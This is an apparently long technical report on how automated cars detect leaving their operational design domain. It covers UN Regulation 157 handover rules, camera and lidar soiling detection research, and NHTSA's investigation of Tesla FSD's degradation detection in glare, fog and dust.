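Drive Pilot's approval in Germany is based on *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The regulation took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself when it makes an emergency stop (paragraph 5.2.3.1).

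The system's central duty, set out in paragraph 5.4.1, is to recognise "all situations" that require it to hand over to the driver. The manufacturer declares which types of situation these are. Paragraph 6.2.3 lists the conditions that must hold before the driver can switch the system on, including a suitable type of road, a successful self-check, and environmental conditions that "allow the operation". If any of these conditions stops holding, the system must generally issue a transition demand immediately, asking the driver to take over.

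Several further paragraphs deal with sensing:

- **7.1.1** sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, for example 46 m for 60 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h.
- **7.1.5** requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten this range, such as slowing down or handing over.
- **5.1.6** requires continuous self-checks. One example is that after the car starts, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range.
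- **7.1.6** requires evidence that ageing will not push the range below the minimum.

The example in 5.1.6 is a sensible solution to the problem of the empty road because it requires a positive detection rather than the absence of an error message. However, a detection proves the range only at that moment. If a car detects a distant lorry at 8 a.m. and fog has formed by 8:20, the car still has to detect the fog.

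The regulation does not specify how often a system may fail to detect that it has left its operational domain. Taken literally, "all situations" allows no failures, which no sensor can achieve. In practice, the manufacturer defines the situations and the approval authority decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Planned and unplanned exits

A **planned event** is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway (paragraph 2.4). An **unplanned event** is unknown in advance but likely to happen at some point, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance (paragraph 2.5). The timing rules for the two kinds of event are very different.

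For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds (5.4.2.1). For an unplanned event, the demand must come "upon detection" (5.4.2.2), with no minimum distance or time before the car reaches the hazard.

In both cases the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the system may begin what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it stops the car by itself (5.4.4.1). After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

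At 95 km/h, a car travels 26.4 m per second, or 264 m in ten seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the system should aim for in this manoeuvre, takes another 87 m. If the car holds its speed for those ten seconds, the system therefore has to issue the transition demand at least 351 m before the end of the motorway, which is easy with a map.

In fog with a visibility of 100 m, neither the driver nor the camera can see the 264 m that the car covers in ten seconds at 95 km/h. Interpolating between the regulation's values gives a required detection range of only 82.5 m at that speed, which the car covers in about three seconds. The car may therefore reach an obstacle before the driver has taken over, so it has to keep driving safely for those ten seconds outside the conditions it was designed for.

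The regulation expects this. The system must continue to operate after the demand and may slow down (5.4.3). It also has to keep its speed low enough to stop for a blocked lane (5.2.4). If the sensors can see a distance $D$, the brakes act after half a second and the car slows at $a$, the highest safe speed satisfies

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2a} = D.$$

With $D = 50$ m and $a = 5$ m/s², the speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h). On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it falls to 57 km/h. The car therefore needs data on both fog and grip, and an error in either gives the wrong speed.

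Suppose a car at 95 km/h enters fog that cuts its sensor range to 50 m, detects the fog instantly and slows at a gentle 2 m/s². For just over three seconds, until it reaches 72 km/h, it is going too fast to stop within its sensor range. If the driver never responds, the car travels about 210 m before the final stop begins and 260 m in all. Braking harder shortens this period but raises the risk from traffic behind. If the car detects the fog two seconds late, it travels more than 50 m further at 95 km/h.

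Whether an event counts as planned depends partly on the car's data. Paragraph 2.5 lists road construction as an example of an unplanned event, but the regulation's list of road tests allows a work zone to fall under the timing rule for either planned or unplanned events. The car can hand over control well before a work zone that is included in its map update. If the update is late, the work zone is an unplanned event, and the car has no warning until its sensors recognise the cones. Better data can therefore increase the warning time without any change to the sensors. HERE Technologies, which supplies the map, cites slowing down before a lane closure as one of its uses.

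Fog reports from cars further ahead could likewise give earlier warning of bad weather, at the cost of more false alarms.

### How authorities test it

An approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, examines the system in three stages. Annex 4 of the regulation covers an audit of the manufacturer's documents, which must state the limits of the domain and explain what happens when the car reaches them. Annex 5 covers tests on a closed track, and Annex 6 covers tests on public roads.

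The track tests cover obstacles thoroughly, checking the detection range by driving towards a dummy pedestrian and a motorcycle target, including targets at the outer edge of the neighbouring lanes. But they are run in conditions where the system can be switched on (Annex 5, paragraph 3.2.1). For untested conditions inside the operating range, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority through the audit. The testers may artificially push the car to its limits (3.2.3), and the authority must verify that the system activates only when environmental conditions are within those limits (5.2). The regulation prescribes no standard rain or fog for this verification.

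On public roads, the authority must check that the driver can't activate the system on an unsuitable stretch of highway or in a town. Checking that the driver can't activate it on a suitable road in unsuitable weather or at the wrong time of day is only "recommended". The recommended scenarios also include the end of a motorway, a tunnel, a work zone and a change in environmental conditions while the system is driving. The authority should try to include the recommended scenarios, but it may accept documents in place of any that don't occur during the test or aren't available in that country.

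A practical reason for this is that testers cannot schedule fog. As a result, the mandatory road tests cover road type, the easiest condition to monitor, and can leave the hardest ones to document review. Even if testers happened to encounter the right weather, the results would establish little about reliability. A monitor that recognised ten heavy showers out of ten could still miss about one in four exits from its operational domain, because a monitor with that miss rate would recognise all ten about 6% of the time.

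Records from cars on the road might partly fill the gap. Paragraph 8.2.1 requires a data recorder that stores each transition demand and whether a planned or an unplanned event caused it. An investigator could compare these entries with weather records to study false alarms. If the system fails to detect that it has left its operational domain, it issues no transition demand, so the recorder stores no entry unless something else happens, such as emergency braking or a collision.

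### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. In early December 2026, almost two months of that period remained.

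The forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation, which suits countries such as the United States that don't use UN type approval. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The new approach relies less on set tests. According to the meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations depend mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This could be an improvement for ODD monitors, because a safety case can draw on years of recorded weather, simulations and experience from cars already sold, while ten hours of test driving may include no fog. The safety case could also estimate how often the monitor fails to detect that the car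 has left its ODD in each condition.

The meeting reports do not list such a rate as a requirement, and a safety case without one could repeat the weakness of the present audit. Whether it does will depend largely on what evidence the authorities ask for. A guidance document meant to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

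Regulation No. 157 may remain an alternative for motorway systems. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), it would no longer apply to a lane-keeping system that an authority had already approved under the new regulation. Mercedes-Benz could then seek approval for its planned Level 3 system under either regulation. At 130 km/h, that system would travel 361 m during a ten-second handover, almost 100 m more than Drive Pilot at its top speed.

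## Cameras and lidars that detect their own blockage

A car's main forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers can keep the glass clean. The side and rear cameras are outside, so mud, frost and water drops collect on their lenses. Researchers at Valeo, a French car-parts supplier that also makes nozzles for washing these cameras, have published much of the work on software that detects dirty lenses, a problem they call soiling.

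*Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2008) describes an older method, which looks for parts of the picture that stay the same from frame to frame and have blurred edges. Dried mud on the lens stays the same while the scene changes as the car drives, and it is too close to be in focus.

### Classifying dirt tile by tile

In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to check each 64-by-64-pixel tile of an image for two kinds of soiling. **Opaque** soiling makes it impossible to tell what is behind it, while **transparent** soiling blurs or distorts the scene but lets its colours show through. A tile with neither is clean. Mud is typically opaque and water typically transparent, though a large drop can distort the scene enough to count as opaque.

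The team collected 76,448 images. Annotators drew rough polygons around the dirt and marked each one as opaque or transparent. Software calculated how much of each tile the polygons covered. Valeo released 5,000 labelled images in a public dataset, which Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) describe in *WoodScape*.

SoilingNet detected about 99% of the soiled tiles, but 29% to 41% of the tiles it reported as soiled were false alarms, depending on the camera. At high speed it often misclassified motion blur as transparent soiling. False alarms that trigger a wash waste water from a tank that has to be refilled.

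The next version, *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020), added a semi-transparent class and changed the network's task to estimating the share of a tile that each class covers. Suppose a tile is 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. A network that reports only the largest class will label it clean, although the three soiled classes cover 53% of it.

They also tested ordinary classification. The network labelled 9% of the clean tiles as soiled and 0.8% of the soiled tiles as clean. A detector that does this well on a dataset could still be a nuisance on the road, because a third of the test tiles were soiled, far more than on a typical drive. If only 1% of tiles were soiled, the network would correctly flag about 99 of every 10,000 tiles and wrongly flag about 890, so nine in ten alarms would be false.

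Software can remove many false alarms by waiting until a tile has stayed flagged for several seconds, but this also delays real warnings. Das and colleagues also report that the network misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque soiling. Waiting helps less with this error, because a cloud can stay in the same tile for a long time on a straight motorway.

Both networks share their first layers with the object-detection software. This saves computing power, but if the shared layers process an unusual image incorrectly, the networks and the object detector could fail together (a common-cause failure).

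### Making dirt

Valeo's team collected real examples by applying dirt to lenses in random patterns, driving around and repeating the process. This is slow, and it never produces the same scene with and without dirt. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) therefore generated dirt with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to turn clean pictures into dirty ones and back.

A CycleGAN alters the whole picture, including parts that should stay clean. A further network therefore finds the dirt in the generated picture $I_s$ and produces a mask $m$, which is 0 where the lens is clean and 1 where the dirt is opaque. The software then pastes only the dirt onto the original picture $I$:

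$$\hat{I} = (1-m)\,I + m\,I_s.$$

The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to label the images by drawing polygons. A detector trained on 8,000 real images scored 73.95% on real test images, and one trained only on synthetic images scored 47.41%. Adding 8,000 synthetic images to the real ones raised the score to 91.71%, while adding flipped and recoloured copies of the real ones raised it only to 78.20%.

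A network that labels the road, vehicles and other parts of a scene scored 56.6 out of 100 on clean images and 34.8 on dirtied versions of the same images.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) uses a more physical method. The researchers sprayed mud onto transparent film, put the film over a lens, photographed a white background and cut out the spots.

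### Results from 2025 and 2026

There is now reason to treat the early scores with some caution. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the public WoodScape images come in runs of seven or eight frames from the same scene, and that the published split puts frames from one run into both the training and test sets. A network can then score well partly by memorizing the scene. They also found wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent labels on roughly half of the images.

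After separating the scenes properly, Beránek and colleagues trained networks to classify every pixel. The best network in their main comparison classified 94.0% of pixels correctly, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet's tiles. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Valeo had used its own much larger private dataset for TiledSoilingNet. Beránek and colleagues also take TiledSoilingNet's tiles to be 4 by 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues seem to describe a four-by-four grid of tiles per image.

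Newer work estimates how much the dirt on a lens matters. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) tested severity scores against human grades from 1 to 5 on 50,458 frames from trucks in normal service. A score based only on the dirty area correlated only weakly with the human ranking (0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). Accounting for opacity raised the correlation to 0.70, and the final version, which also accounts for where the dirt is, reached 0.79. Adding synthetic dirt from a newer image generator made the ranking worse, because some patches labelled transparent looked opaque.

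The same system smooths its score over time, giving the newest frame a weight of about 0.25 and the previous smoothed score the rest. This roughly halved the jitter. It delays warnings only slightly. After a sudden splash, the smoothed score takes about eight frames to register 90% of the change, or a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second.

In *A Study on Camera Soiling Detection Model and Safety Assurance Approach*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues connected a soiling detector to a real car's safety functions. With mud and water drops on the lens, the car handed over control or made an emergency stop. Their detector also did better than an ordinary image-based one on types of dirt missing from its training data, which matters because no dataset will contain every kind of dirt.

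### Other ways to check a sensor

**Electrical and timing checks** are the simplest. The sensor measures its own voltage and temperature, and the computer checks that each frame arrives on time, in sequence and uncorrupted. These checks catch a broken cable, an overheating chip or dropped frames. They cannot catch mud, because a camera with a covered lens can still send black frames on time. They can also miss slow ageing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists a weakening laser as a fault that shortens a lidar's range, but the lidar may still deliver every frame on schedule.

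A lidar can detect blockage using the echo from its own window. Dirt on the window reflects part of each pulse back in well under a nanosecond, much sooner than anything on the road could. Dark dirt is harder to detect because it absorbs the light, leaving a sector with no echoes. Open sky also returns no echoes, and *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) points out that a black object can be invisible to lidar too.

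Airborne dust produces echoes from beyond the lidar's window. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a paper on self-driving software on building sites, reports that dense dust near the vehicle returned the strongest echo and dominated the lidar's output. The software flags echoes below an intensity threshold, which it sets separately for each sensor because different models report intensity on different scales.

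**Radar blockage detection** checks for a general weakening of echoes, since mud or water on the radar's cover absorbs some of the signal. The road surface, guardrails and other cars normally return a steady supply of echoes. An empty road through flat country may return few, so a working radar can look blocked there.

**Loss of contrast or texture** can reveal a covered camera without any knowledge of the scene. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a simple detector based on this for surveillance cameras in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*. It detected 67% of the covered-lens and scene-change events it was designed for, and under 2% of other tampering. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but a detector that averages one every three hours, a high rate for a car, would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

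**Comparison with mapped landmarks** tests the whole chain from lens to software. If the map shows a sign 80 m ahead and the camera does not detect it, the cause could be dirt, fog, ageing or a misaligned camera, but it could also be a lorry in front of the sign or an outdated map. The comparison does not distinguish between these causes. Landmarks also tend to make the sensor seem better than it is, because road signs are large and reflective. Detecting one at 100 m does not prove that the car could detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at that distance.

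**Disagreement between sensors** can reveal a fault without a map. If the radar tracks a car 90 m ahead and the camera shows nothing, one of them is probably wrong. It is hard to tell which, since radar can report ghost objects when its signal bounces off a wall. Possenti and colleagues note that software which combines sensors can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. Voting among three sensors helps if one has failed, but in fog the camera and lidar may both miss the car and outvote the radar that detected it. A car that relies on cameras alone, as Tesla's do, has no other type of sensor to compare them with.

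### Dirt, fog or nothing to see

A pale image with little detail can come from a dirty lens, fog, or an empty road under a white sky. Washing the lens helps only in the first case. A car that mistakes fog for dirt will waste water and may keep driving too fast while it washes. If it mistakes dirt for fog, it may hand over to the driver when two seconds of spraying would have been enough. Reporting dirt or fog when the scene is just empty is a false alarm.

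Researchers have not always distinguished these cases. *SoildNet* (2019) lists fog as a type of soiling alongside grass and mud. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that moisture from fog can condense on the lens, so the cases can also occur together.

Software can tell a film on the lens from fog by measuring contrast at two distances. A thin, even film reduces contrast by about the same factor for near and far objects, while fog reduces it more with every metre. For example, a film might leave 40% of the contrast at every distance, while fog with a visibility of 100 m leaves about 55% at 20 m but only 9% at 80 m. On an empty road there may be nothing to measure at 80 m, and a moderate loss of contrast at 20 m fits either explanation. Real dirt makes the two harder to separate because it also blurs the picture, and blur erases small, distant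 objects first.

| Check | Dirty lens | Clean lens in fog | Clean lens, empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a mark stay in the same place as the car moves and turns? | Usually, though water drops can run | No | No, though sky can look like one |
| Contrast of near objects | Low behind the dirt | Slightly to moderately reduced | Normal |
| Contrast of distant objects | Low behind the dirt | Very low | Nothing to measure |
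| Mapped sign 80 m ahead | May be missing | Probably missing | Visible, if there is one |
| Radar | Detects objects the camera misses | Detects objects the camera misses | Detects little as well |
| Effect of washing | Picture improves | No lasting change | No change |

A car can test for a dirty lens by washing it. If the picture improves and stays better, the lens was dirty. If it doesn't improve, the cause may be fog or an empty scene, or the lens may still be dirty because the mud has dried on, the nozzle is frozen or the tank is empty. The car therefore also needs to check that water came out.

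### What the ODD monitor needs

Correctly detecting that a sensor is dirty is not enough for an ODD monitor to decide whether the car may continue, because a dirty or damaged sensor may still partly work. *VALISENS* (2025) reports on-road tests in which an object detector's score fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens. Similarly, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a laser scanner that could detect nearby objects through sawdust stuck to its window.

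Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, replaces the healthy-or-faulty flag with a score from 0 to 1. A network estimates the severity $s_i$ of twelve problems, including fog, glare and a covered lens, and combines them as

$$H = \prod_i (1-s_i)^{k_i},$$

where a larger $k_i$ marks a more dangerous problem. Fog of severity 0.3 gives a score of 0.63, which Aher classes as degraded. A covered lens of the same severity gives 0.52, which is critical.

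In tests with artificially degraded images, the score fell below its warning level before an object detector lost a fifth of its accuracy. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, and how much warning time that gives depends on how fast the fog thickens or the mud builds up. For covered lenses, the score correlated only weakly with the detector's accuracy (0.25), because dirt does little harm to detection until it overlaps an object.

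An ODD monitor could more directly use an estimate of the remaining range in metres. A camera with 70 m of range left falls short of the 90 m that Regulation No. 157 requires at 100 km/h, but 70 m is enough at 60 km/h, so the car could continue at that speed in a restricted operational domain. The estimate should cover each direction separately, because mud on the left side of a lens does not shorten the view to the right. It should also specify the object to be detected, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes.

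The software should report the uncertainty along with its range estimate, rather than only a flag or a single number. If it estimates 95 m but the true range could be anywhere from 75 to 115 m, the monitor should use 75 m and forbid 100 km/h.

One way to get such an estimate is to record how far away the sensors first detect mapped signs and other vehicles. This takes many detections, because a camera that detects only 90% of signs at a given distance still has a 12% chance of detecting twenty in a row. If there is a sign every 50 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to pass twenty, and it may have entered fog in that time. Using fewer signs makes the estimate more current but less certain.

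The range can also be calculated from a model of the sensor. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) derives the probability of detection from the signal-to-noise ratio, then combines the probabilities for sensors whose views overlap. If two sensors each detect an object 80% of the time and fail independently, at least one detects it 96% of the time. In fog, cameras and lidar do not fail independently, so 96% would be too high.

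The stated uncertainty also has to be right in each kind of weather. If an eighth of the data comes from fog, a range interval that contains the true value 97% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in fog still contains it about 90% of the time overall. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for steering and other actuators in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*. They predict whether a car with damaged actuators can still follow its planned path, using methods meant to make the statistical guarantee hold within different operating regimes as well as on average. A range estimate could use the same approach, with separate checks for rain, fog and darkness.

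On an empty road, the sensors may detect nothing distant for a minute. The last good measurement is then a minute old, so the lower end of the interval should fall even if the lens is clean and the air is clear.

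## Tesla's degradation detection and the crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, so the driver is responsible for judging the conditions. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also handles junctions and city streets. Since 2017, Tesla and American safety investigators have disagreed about whether a car with a Level 2 system should also check the conditions itself.

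The dispute began with a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for roads without cross traffic, but the car let the driver use it on this one. In its 2017 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which allowed long periods of inattention and use that went against Tesla's guidance. The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them, by design, to the conditions they are meant for, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

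In March 2019 a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could operate as a contributing cause. It also criticised the road safety regulator, NHTSA, for having no way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

Tesla replied that limits of this kind don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where and when to use it. This is consistent with J3016, which makes the driver responsible for judging the conditions. But assigning drivers that responsibility doesn't address the NTSB's concern about those who weren't meeting it.

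Both Florida crashes happened on a type of road that was unsuitable for Autopilot, and a car can look up the road type on a map. By the time of the second crash, General Motors' Super Cruise already used a map to restrict where it could operate. A similar geofence would probably have kept Autopilot off both roads, but it would not help with low sun or blowing dust on an approved road.

### The investigation of FSD

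NHTSA began investigating that second kind of problem in October 2024, when it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA did not dispute that drivers were responsible for choosing the conditions, but in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla that November, it suggested that they might not know they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". It also asked whether the car gave drivers enough information to recognise in real time that FSD had reached its limits. NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear for itself, which excludes ordinary rain and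 darkness because the wipers and headlights can deal with them.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In this report's terms, the software is an ODD monitor for visibility, although Tesla doesn't accept that a Level 2 system has a domain to enforce.

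In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), NHTSA has to take this step before it can seek a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer models, and lists nine crashes and one death. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

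In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 its investigation focused on the degradation detection system's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar environments, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

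These are an investigator's preliminary findings, and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars had a safety defect. Nine crashes also can't show how often the monitor fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it warned drivers in time. A driver who gets an early alert and takes over usually avoids a crash, so late alerts are bound to be common in a sample of crashes.

The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA could not search uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling, according to the agency's companion document closing the preliminary evaluation. By October 2025 the agency had opened a separate audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

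Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla itself concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak result, because an alert that came one second earlier would count as an effect even if the crash still happened, and Tesla apparently found no likely effect on the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

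Tesla's full answer is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that, in a case *The Washington Post* brought over similar secrecy, the judge let Tesla's software versions and crash narratives stay confidential but was not persuaded that releasing data on the operational design domain would do harm.

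### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a much more detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The list is a good guide to the evidence needed to judge this kind of monitor.

In Request 7, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity, such as a dust cloud, after it first comes into view. The agency also asks how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how long after first detection it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

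A delay of a few seconds in alerting the driver can cause a crash. Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h towards a lorry that has stopped 150 m ahead in a dust cloud. The monitor takes two seconds to detect the dust and one more to issue the alert, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking. The car would travel 153 m in that time, so it would hit the lorry at full speed. With an instant alert, the car would travel 69 m while the driver reacted and 64 m while braking at 6 m/s², stopping about 16 m short of the lorry.

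The time between the alert and disengagement also matters. If FSD disengages one second after the alert and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car travels for 1.5 seconds, or about 42 m, with nobody driving. Regulation No. 157 normally gives a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready already, so the interval can be shorter, but only if real drivers are ready. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it disengages.

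Request 8 is for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show where the domain's boundary should be. If FSD needs to detect a stopped car at 130 m when traveling at a given speed, but can do so at only 80 m in a given fog, the monitor should treat that fog as outside the domain at that speed.

Request 15 concerns two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks for the four counts that make up a confusion matrix:

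- degraded conditions that the detector recognised (true positives)
- degraded conditions that it missed (false negatives)
- clear conditions that it flagged as degraded (false positives)
- clear conditions that it correctly accepted (true negatives)

It also asks for the threshold at which the detector triggers, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. The breakdown is needed because a low overall miss rate can hide poor detection of one condition. A detector that recognised 950 of 1,000 degraded scenes would have a 5% miss rate, but the 50 it missed could be every dust scene in the set.

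Such counts also depend on how scenes are judged to be clear. People who label the test images by eye can miss a distant car that haze has hidden completely, and the detector is then scored as correct for agreeing with them. Labels from a radar or a roadside visibility meter would avoid this.

Setting a detection threshold means trading false alarms against missed exits from the operational domain. In Request 16, NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Tesla has had good reason to reduce false braking, because NHTSA had been investigating complaints of unexpected braking since 2022. NHTSA closed that investigation the day it sent this request. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited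 a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That may be some reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed exits, though the investigation covered unexpected braking in general, not specifically braking for fog or glare.

In Request 14, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it studied the effect on drivers. A silent alert has no effect until the driver looks at the screen. A driver who glances at it every ten seconds will see the alert five seconds late on average, during which the car travels 139 m at 100 km/h. A driver who keeps their eyes on the road, as Tesla instructs, may see it even later. The quieter alert might still be an improvement if the old one went off so often that drivers had learned to ignore it.

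For each crash, NHTSA also asks how many visibility alerts the system generated on that drive, and whether each was visual, audible or "non-driver facing". A non-driver-facing alert would mean that the software had detected the problem without warning the driver, which calls for a better display. If the software failed to detect the fog at all, the detector itself would need to be improved.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the alerts and the changes to reduce false braking. The answers on delays, detection distances and confusion-matrix counts were still due on 12 August. The memo is dated 6 August and does not include any of Tesla's answers.

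### A monitor that uses the cameras it is checking

Suppose FSD's perception is effectively blind during one hour in 10,000. A separate monitor watches for this and misses 1% of cases. If the two fail independently, both fail together in

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of all hours, so the car drives blind without an alert for one hour in a million.

If the monitor uses the same cameras, and whatever blinds the perception also blinds the monitor in half of the cases, the monitor misses all of those. Unnoticed blindness then takes up at least one hour of driving in 20,000. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have at least 50 hours of unnoticed blindness every day instead of one.

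This is a common-cause failure, and a short formula shows how much it matters. Let $p$ be the share of hours in which perception is blind, $q$ the share of those in which the monitor is blind for the same reason, and $m$ the monitor's miss rate in the remaining cases. The share of hours with unnoticed blindness is

$$p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,m\bigr).$$

With $p$ fixed at one in 10,000, the formula gives:

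| Blindness shared with the monitor ($q$) | Other cases missed ($m$) | Unnoticed blindness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 hour in 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 1% | 1 hour in about 20,000 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 hour in about 20,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 hour in about 92,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 hour in about 500,000 |

While half of the blindness is shared, making the monitor ten times better at the cases it can see makes the car hardly any safer. Developers could spend years lowering $m$ and report better results on their test set with little gain in safety. To get within a factor of two of the independent monitor, they would have to cut the shared portion to about 1%.

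The one-half is an assumption. NHTSA has not published a value for Tesla's cars, and nine crashes are too few to calculate one. The true figure could be much lower, because two systems that share a camera need not fail at the same time. When a camera faces the sun, simple software can recognise the large white patch in the image even if the patch hides the car ahead. Dario and colleagues tested an out-of-distribution monitor on runway images, and it rejected most of the foggiest ones even though it shared a camera with the network it was checking.

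Degradation is harder to detect when the picture still looks normal. Thin dust can hide a grey car 120 m away while nearby lane lines remain sharp. If the monitor relies on the perception software's list of detected objects, it can't distinguish this scene from an empty road, and a dirty lens causes the same problem. This could explain crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead and gave no useful warning, although NHTSA has not published the cause of each failure.

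### Better image processing

Tesla's public response to glare is to improve the perception itself. NHTSA notes that on an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla presented "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. An image processor normally turns the light measured at each pixel of a camera's sensor into a picture, often reducing thousands of brightness levels to a few hundred. That can erase a dark car next to a low sun, but software that works from the original measurements keeps the difference in brightness.

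This could help a good deal with moderate glare, but not once a pixel has reached its maximum, because more light no longer changes the reading. It also helps less in fog, which removes contrast before the light gets to the camera. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, only about 1% of an object's contrast is left at 150 m, and random variation in the light itself can be about that large.

In the worked example, halving the time that perception is blind would cut unnoticed blindness from one hour in 20,000 to one in 40,000. That helps, but the monitor would still miss half of the blind time that remains. That share might even rise if the improvement removes the obvious white-outs that the monitor was good at catching and leaves the subtle cases.

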